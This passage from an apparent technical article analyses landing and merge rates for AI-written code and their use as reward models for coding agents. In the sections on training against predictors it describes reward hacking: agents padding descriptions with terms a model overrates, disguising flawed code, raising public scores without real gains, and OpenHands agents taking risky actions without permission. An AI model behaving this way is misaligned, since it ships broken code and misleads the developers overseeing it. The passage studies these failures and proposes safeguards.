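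Management's wishes may also affect landing rates. To get more of the agent's fixes reviewed, the Meta team worked with other teams on incentives for reviewing AI-written code. It also rewrote the fixes' titles and descriptions to make the agent's reasoning easier to follow. The incentives were for reviewing fixes, not approving them, and there is no direct evidence that engineers landed bad fixes to please anyone. However, Maddila and colleagues don't compare landing rates before and after these steps, so their effect is unknown. At Google, the three developers who carried out the number conversions had also helped shape the tool, which Ziftci and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. The code's owners still had to approve the changes, which limits how much that bias could affect what landed.

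The tasks also suit the tools. Each of Google's 174 bugs had a known fix of fewer than 150 lines and a test that could confirm it, and the researchers excluded reports with screenshots. One of the migrations began in parts of the codebase where reviewers were already available. These choices are sensible for introducing a tool, but they make the labels a poor guide to how the agent would perform on vaguer or larger tasks.

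On balance, a company's label shows more reliably than an open-source project's whether someone looked at a change and whether the author's name affected the decision. Its advantage on correctness is smaller. Meta checks that the test passes in the main codebase after a fix lands, a check that many open-source merges don't get. But a passing test doesn't rule out other damage, and Maddila and colleagues don't report how many landed fixes engineers later withdrew.

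### What comparable rates would require

The published figures don't show which of these systems is better, because they measure different things. Meta's 73% for new tests is the share accepted after strict filtering, its 25.5% for test repairs is a share of all fixes, including those nobody reviewed, and Google's 74% for number conversions is a share of submitted work. The 25.5% also doesn't show that Meta's agent is worse than the agents on GitHub, where projects merged 71.5% of the requests in AIDev's curated subset. A developer on GitHub may discard several bad attempts before opening a request, whereas Meta's system publishes every fix that passes its checks.

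Even the unit of counting can change the result. Suppose a system shows four patches for each of 100 bugs, and engineers land one patch for 60 of the bugs. The landing rate is 15% per patch and 60% per bug. To make rates comparable, a company would have to publish:

- how many tasks were eligible, under what rules, and how many the agent attempted
- how many patches it generated for each task, and how many each filter removed
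- how many tasks had a patch that engineers saw, reviewed, approved and landed within a fixed period, such as 30 days
- how much of the landed code engineers had changed
- how many landed changes engineers withdrew or repaired within, say, 90 days
- the same counts for human-written changes on similar tasks

We need human figures to interpret an agent's landing rate because people's work doesn't always pass review either. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches they saw, so an agent with a landing rate of 60% might be close to human performance on some tasks and far below it on others. The Meta and Google systems used models from 2025 or earlier, including Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their rates don't show what current agents can do.

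A company could also measure how much good work its filters discard. It would mix a random sample of withheld patches with the usual ones and send them to reviewers without saying which were which. If about 20% of the withheld patches were acceptable, a sample of 250 would estimate that share to within 5 percentage points. Reviewers would have to read about 200 bad patches, which the filter exists to prevent, but the company would gain labels for the kind of work missing from its landing record.

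## Models that predict merges, used as reward models

Researchers first built models that predict merges for a job other than training agents, which was helping maintainers choose what to review next.

### Predictors for sorting a review queue

An early tool, PRioritizer, ranked a project's open pull requests by how likely each was to receive an update within a set period, normally a day. Dey reports that it was right 85% of the time on past data from 475 projects. An update may be a complaint, so Dey's own model predicts whether a project will merge a request within a month. Dey defines a request's quality as the probability of that merge, reasoning that the person who decides already weighs the relevant circumstances.

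With 14 features, the model had an AUC of 0.95. The most informative feature was how long the request had been open, which nobody knows when the request arrives. The number of earlier requests from the author and to the repository was also important, as was the share of them that projects had accepted.

Dey left out one apparently strong predictor, the author's official relationship to the project, because GitHub may update it after a merge. If a project merges a newcomer's first request, the newcomer becomes a contributor, and GitHub's record of that request may then show the new status. A model trained on the record would predict the merge from one of its consequences. In Dey's data, no author's status ever changed over a project's history, which suggests that GitHub supplied current statuses for old requests. The same problem could affect the nf-core study, where the odds ratios for a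 merge were 18.89 for members and owners and 7.70 for contributors.

*Early Prediction for Merged vs Abandoned Code Changes in Modern Code Reviews* (Islam, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) presents PredCR, a predictor built from 146,612 changes in the review records of Eclipse, LibreOffice and GerritHub. About 12% of the changes were abandoned. PredCR uses 25 features that are available when an author submits a change. The table shows how well it did with each group of features alone.

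| Features | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Reviewers, such as their experience | 0.77 |
| Author, such as earlier merge rate | 0.67 |
| Project, such as weekly activity | 0.58 |
| Code, such as lines and files changed | 0.57 |
| Text, such as length of description | 0.53 |
| All 25 | 0.85 |

A maintainer with limited time can reasonably start with changes by people whose work usually gets merged. But in training, an agent may make several attempts at one task, all with the same reviewers, author and project. Only PredCR's text and code features can differ between these attempts, and they are its two weakest feature groups. Its overall AUC of 0.85 is therefore almost no evidence of whether it could pick the best attempt. The code features are also only counts, which don't measure whether the code works.

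A model that predicts merges can also underrate newcomers when it is used to compare work from different accounts. Islam and colleagues tried to reduce bias against new authors, meaning people with fewer than ten changes, and PredCR had an AUC of 0.79 for them. But among changes that were eventually merged, it predicted a merge for only 42% to 61% of those by new authors, depending on the project, compared with 89% to 92% for all authors. As a reward model, PredCR would treat much of the newcomers' acceptable code as a failure.

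An agent's own record has a similar effect. *Merged, Not Measured* found that repositories accepted 37% of performance fixes from an agent they had never dealt with, and 70% once they had merged at least 20 of its pull requests. Using this record makes a predictor more accurate, but it also makes the predictor score the same patch higher when it comes from a familiar agent.

### The OpenHands critic

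OpenHands is an open platform where people work with a coding agent in conversation. Wang and colleagues trained their critic on 37,855 of these conversations and kept another 386 to test it. The critic takes as input the record of an agent's work instead of the author's history. They divided both sets of conversations into a total of 151,837 segments, each of which begins with a user's request and ends when the agent declares the work finished.

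Most segments have no known outcome. Only 9,750 (6%) have a merge label, and 5,349 (4%) have a code-survival label. To compute survival, Wang and colleagues match each commit in a pull request to the segment that produced it, then count how many of the segment's lines remain in the final merged change:

$$\text{survival}(s) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines of } c \text{ in the final change}}{\sum_{c \in C_s} \text{lines in } c}.$$

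Here $C_s$ is the set of commits from segment $s$, and the lines are those a commit adds or modifies. Suppose a user asks the agent to fix the empty-configuration crash, then asks it to add a progress message, and later deletes the message before the project merges the pull request.

| Segment | Lines committed | Lines that remain | Merge label | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the crash | 30 + 10 | 24 + 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
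| Add a progress message | 60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The merge label gives both segments full credit, while survival gives them different scores. But a line counts as surviving only if the same text appears in the same file, so if the user moves a working function to another file, every line counts as lost.

To learn from the unlabelled segments, Wang and colleagues defined 24 behaviour features. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's work, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a demand to undo the work, and two record infrastructure failures. OpenAI's o3 model labelled the features in each segment without access to the outcome.

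The critic is a 4-billion-parameter language model trained to predict the features and the outcome together. It learns to predict features from every segment, and outcomes from the few segments where the outcome is known. Both predictions come from the same network, so segments without a known outcome still affect how it represents an agent's work. The trained critic takes about 1 second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

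The critic accepts at most 64,000 tokens and drops the beginning of anything longer. More than a tenth of the real segments exceed that limit. Each segment begins with the user's request, so the critic may be scoring these longer segments without the request in its input.

### Reading the accuracy figures

On real merges, the critic trained on merge labels and behaviour features has an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines precision, the share of predicted merges that were real, with recall, the share of real merges that the model found. About 75% of the labelled test segments belong to merged requests. A program that always answers "merged" therefore has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which gives

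$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 1}{0.75 + 1} = 0.86.$$

The critic's precision and recall are the same to two decimal places, so at its chosen cutoff it predicts "merged" nearly every time. The results from Pansuriya and colleagues have the same weakness. Their best model has an F1 of 0.958, but always predicting "merged" gives 0.957 because projects merged 92% of the requests in their data.

AUC avoids this problem, and the best model from Pansuriya and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.676. Wang and colleagues also trained a critic solely on SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks scored by tests. Its AUC was 0.48 on real merges and 0.45 on survival, even though its F1 on merges was 0.85.

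Wang and colleagues conclude that success on benchmarks is misaligned with success in real use. But this critic also did poorly on benchmark work. When it chose among eight attempts at the same SWE-bench task, its choice passed the tests 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Because the critic couldn't recognise passing code, its results are weak evidence about whether passing code gets merged. They do show that a developer can't assume a critic trained on benchmark tasks will work on real ones.

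### Whether code survival is a better label

Wang and colleagues recommend survival over merges as a training target because the critic trained on survival had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the one trained on merges. However, they scored each critic on its own target, and survival may be easier to predict from a record of the agent's work. If so, the higher AUC wouldn't make survival a better measure of quality.

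Most of the gap also depends on the behaviour features. Without them, the survival critic's AUC is 0.65 and the merge critic's is 0.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 1,100 and 1,500 test segments. Adding the features raised the survival critic's AUC by 0.04 and lowered the merge critic's by 0.06.

The results don't support another argument for survival, that a score between 0 and 1 captures partial success. The critic with the AUC of 0.69 used survival as a yes-or-no label, counting a segment as a success only if every line remained. Counting a survival of at least 0.5 as a success gave an AUC of 0.54, and predicting the continuous score gave 0.51.

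A finer reward didn't reliably improve the final results in one reinforcement learning study either. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding the share of tests passed with rewarding only a full pass. Rewarding the share gave the model a learning signal more often, but partly correct attempts could push the model in conflicting directions that cancelled out.

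It is fairer to compare the labels by testing both critics on the same task. With the behaviour features, the survival critic's choice among eight SWE-bench attempts passed 73.8% of the time and the merge critic's passed 72.1%, a difference of two or three of the 148 tasks. The argument for survival is still stronger in principle, because survival doesn't credit a segment whose code someone deleted, but these results don't show that it makes a better reward.

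### Choosing attempts and training examples

On the 148 tasks where some of the eight attempts passed and others failed, the best critic picked a passing attempt 73.8% of the time, 15.9 points above random choice. The choice makes no difference on the other tasks, so the gain over all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is 4.6 points, from 73.2% to 77.8%. A perfect critic would have reached 100% on the 148 tasks, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible gain.

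Some of that gain may come from the critic recognising which model wrote an attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each supplied four of the eight attempts. When the critic chose among four attempts by a single model, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus.

Two of the weaker critics both scored 45.6% on the mixed attempts, possibly because both were effectively picking at random from the weaker model's attempts. If so, the stronger model's attempts passed about 70% of the time, and a critic could score close to 73.8% by always choosing that model. The published averages can't confirm this, but a developer should check for it before using the critic to compare attempts by one agent.

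Wang and colleagues also used the critic to decide when to stop making attempts. The system accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5, which took 1.35 attempts on average and gained 17.7 points over a random choice. The benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points in the same test, although it did worse than random at picking the best of eight. Much of the gain from early stopping may therefore depend little on how well the critic judges attempts.

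For the fine-tuning experiment, they trained copies of a coding model on three sets of 3,673 segments and tested them on SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 46.2% |
| Segments with the critic's highest scores | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code survived in full | 50.4% |

The critic's selection solved six more tasks than the original model, which could easily be chance. Selecting by the recorded outcome did better, but that set has an advantage besides survival. All its segments contain at least one commit, because a survival score requires one, while a random segment may contain no finished code. Comparing it with a random set of segments that have commits would show how much survival itself contributes.

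Wang and colleagues present the critic as a possible reward for reinforcement learning, but in their experiments they use it only to choose among attempts and select training data.

### Training an agent against the predictor

In reinforcement learning, the agent produces new work in response to the scores, so it can find whatever the model overrates. In the nf-core study's regression, for example, the odds ratios are 5.50 for pull requests that mention security, 3.20 for those with a checklist and 1.80 for those that mention tests. An agent that added all three would multiply its predicted odds of a merge by about 32 without changing the code, which would raise a predicted chance of 50% to 97%.

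Some misleading correlations in the OpenHands data are less obvious. Segments in which the agent repeated a failed action at least three times had a success rate 6 points higher than other segments in real use, but 20 points lower on SWE-bench. Taking risky actions without permission and adding unrequested features were also associated with slightly better outcomes in real use. Perhaps these behaviours are more common in long tasks that users care about finishing. A critic that learned these correlations could reward the agent for the behaviours themselves.

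A rare error can do serious damage once the agent has enough chances to exploit it. Take an agent whose attempts at a task have these invented probabilities and scores:

| Attempt | Share of attempts | Predicted chance of a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 0.80 |
| Flawed | 48% | 0.40 |
| Flawed, with a description the model overrates | 2% | 0.95 |

If the agent makes $n$ attempts and submits the one with the highest score, the probability that the submission is sound is $0.98^n - 0.48^n$, because this requires at least one sound attempt and no overrated ones.

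| Attempts | Average winning score | Chance that the winner is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 87% |
| 16 | 0.84 | 72% |
| 64 | 0.91 | 27% |

In reward over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while quality peaks and then falls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers optimised against one reward model and used a separate one to stand in for true quality. Quality, as measured by the second model, rose, peaked and then fell. The curve differed depending on whether the researchers optimised by choosing the best of several attempts or by reinforcement learning.

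Reinforcement learning also changes how often the agent produces each kind of attempt. To limit this, developers commonly penalise the agent for moving away from its starting behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of attempt $y$, $s(y)$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best the agent can do is to produce attempts with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}.$$

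In the example, 84% of attempts are sound when $\beta$ is 0.1. Weakening the penalty to 0.02 reduces that to about 1%, because nearly all attempts then use the overrated description. The score is higher at 0.02, so the developer can't use it to find the right setting.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, though each round helps less. Retraining a merge predictor this way would require maintainers to review the agent's newest and highest-scoring work, including any code whose flaws the agent had learned to disguise.

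*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly improved programs using a public set of evaluations, and measured the results on hidden tasks. The public score rose without a gain on the hidden tasks in 73.8% of the runs on graphics-processor code and 46.8% of those on algorithm problems. The overall share of such runs grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. A learned predictor that only reads a change may be easier to fool than these evaluations, which ran the code, but the study didn't test one.

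### Hiding who wrote the change

A better reward model would start by leaving out the author's name, the account's history and the name of the agent. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-repair system whose reward model reads only the patch, not even the bug report, so that it can't favour patches for easier bugs. The reward model was trained on test results instead of merges. Agents trained with the full system solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, 22.9 points more than the original model, but that gain includes the effect of fine-tuning on working repairs from a stronger model.

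A model that reads only the patch can't recognise a clean fix for the wrong bug, so a merge predictor also needs the issue and the surrounding code. The pull request description is harder to handle because it can contain useful explanations, exaggerated claims and clues to the author's identity. A developer could replace it with a neutral summary generated from the code.

Even with names removed, a reward model could predict merges more accurately by recognising an agent's style, because merge rates still differ between agents after the adjustments that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues made. To check for this, a developer could train a second model to guess the agent from the same inputs. If it guesses well, the reward model may be using the same clues.

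### Comparing changes within one project and task

Hiding the author doesn't stop a model from learning that some projects merge nearly everything. Comparing two attempts at the same task does. Suppose the log-odds of a merge are $u + s$, where $u$ covers everything the attempts share, including the project and the task, and $s$ depends on the code. If maintainers judge attempts A and B independently and merge exactly one, the probability that it is A is

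$$\frac{e^{u+s_A}}{e^{u+s_A}+e^{u+s_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

The project's leniency is the same for both patches in a pair, so it cancels out and a model trained on such pairs learns nothing from it. BoostAPR's reward model trains partly on pairs of patches, and test results determine which patch is better. The blind judge in *Merged, Not Measured* compared merged and rejected fixes from the same agent and repository, but for different tasks.

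Public merge records contain few suitable pairs of solutions, and a project may close the second solution in a pair only because it duplicates the first. A developer would probably have to ask maintainers to compare solutions directly, which takes reviewers' time but avoids treating a duplicate as a worse solution.

### Separating "wanted" from "sound"

A single merge prediction also combines whether the project wants a change with whether the code is good. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of wanting one change and a 90% chance of finding its code sound. For a second change, the chances are 90% and 40%. If a merge requires both conditions and they are independent, the first change has a 27% chance of being merged and the second has a 36% chance. The predictor gives the second change the higher score, although the project is much less likely to find its code sound.

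Merge labels alone can't separate the two probabilities, because 60% and 60% also multiply to 36%. The developer needs two models. One would use the issue and the project, before any code exists, to estimate whether the maintainers want the change. The other would score the code itself, and would be trained on test results, comparisons between attempts and reviewers' specific objections. The first model's score would train the agent to decide whether to submit, and the second's would train its coding.

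*What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) tested something close to the first model, using features of the issue and the project to predict whether Copilot's pull requests would be merged. Its weakest type of model had a median AUC of 0.65. The study notes that a project may decline correct code for a feature that isn't a priority. But the models' predictions also depend on whether Copilot can do the task, since a vague issue may lead to bad code. To measure demand more directly, a developer would need pull requests that were closed with a stated reason. Google's repair system similarly uses one filter for the bug report and another for the patch.

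### Reporting uncertainty

A reward model is least reliable on work unlike its training data, and optimising against it tends to lead an agent towards such work. One safeguard is to train several models on different samples of the data, average their scores, and lower the average when the scores differ. Suppose three models score one patch 0.98, 0.95 and 0.50, and another 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76. The first patch has the higher average, 0.81 against 0.78. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average gives 0.59 and 0.76, so the second patch ranks higher.

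Early tools for ordering reviews rarely accounted for uncertainty. *Using Machine Intelligence to Prioritise Code Review Requests* (2021) found only one existing approach that did. Disagreement between models also misses errors that they share. If every model learned from the same records that mentioning security predicts a merge, they would all make the same error with high confidence.

### Testing identical changes under different metadata

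A developer can check for such shared errors by changing the author, agent name, account history or wording of the description in a set of pull requests while keeping the code the same. A good model's score for the code should barely change. The nf-core regression would fail this test, because changing an author's status from contributor to member multiplies the predicted odds of a merge by about 2.5, which would raise a 70% chance to 85%.

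A model that gave every change the same score would pass, so the developer also needs the opposite test, which keeps the metadata fixed and adds a defect. For example, reversing the condition that checks for an empty configuration file should lower the score. If a longer description raises the score by 0.10 and the reversed condition lowers it by 0.02, an agent can gain more from writing a longer description than it loses by breaking the code.

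A reward model that passes both tests before training still needs checking during training, because the agent will keep producing changes that the tests didn't include. The developer should regularly sample the agent's highest-scoring work, run hidden tests on it and ask maintainers to review it blind. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests tracking how closely the reward model's scores agree with a separate measure of quality. If that agreement weakens while the average score rises, the developer should stop training and correct the reward model before continuing.
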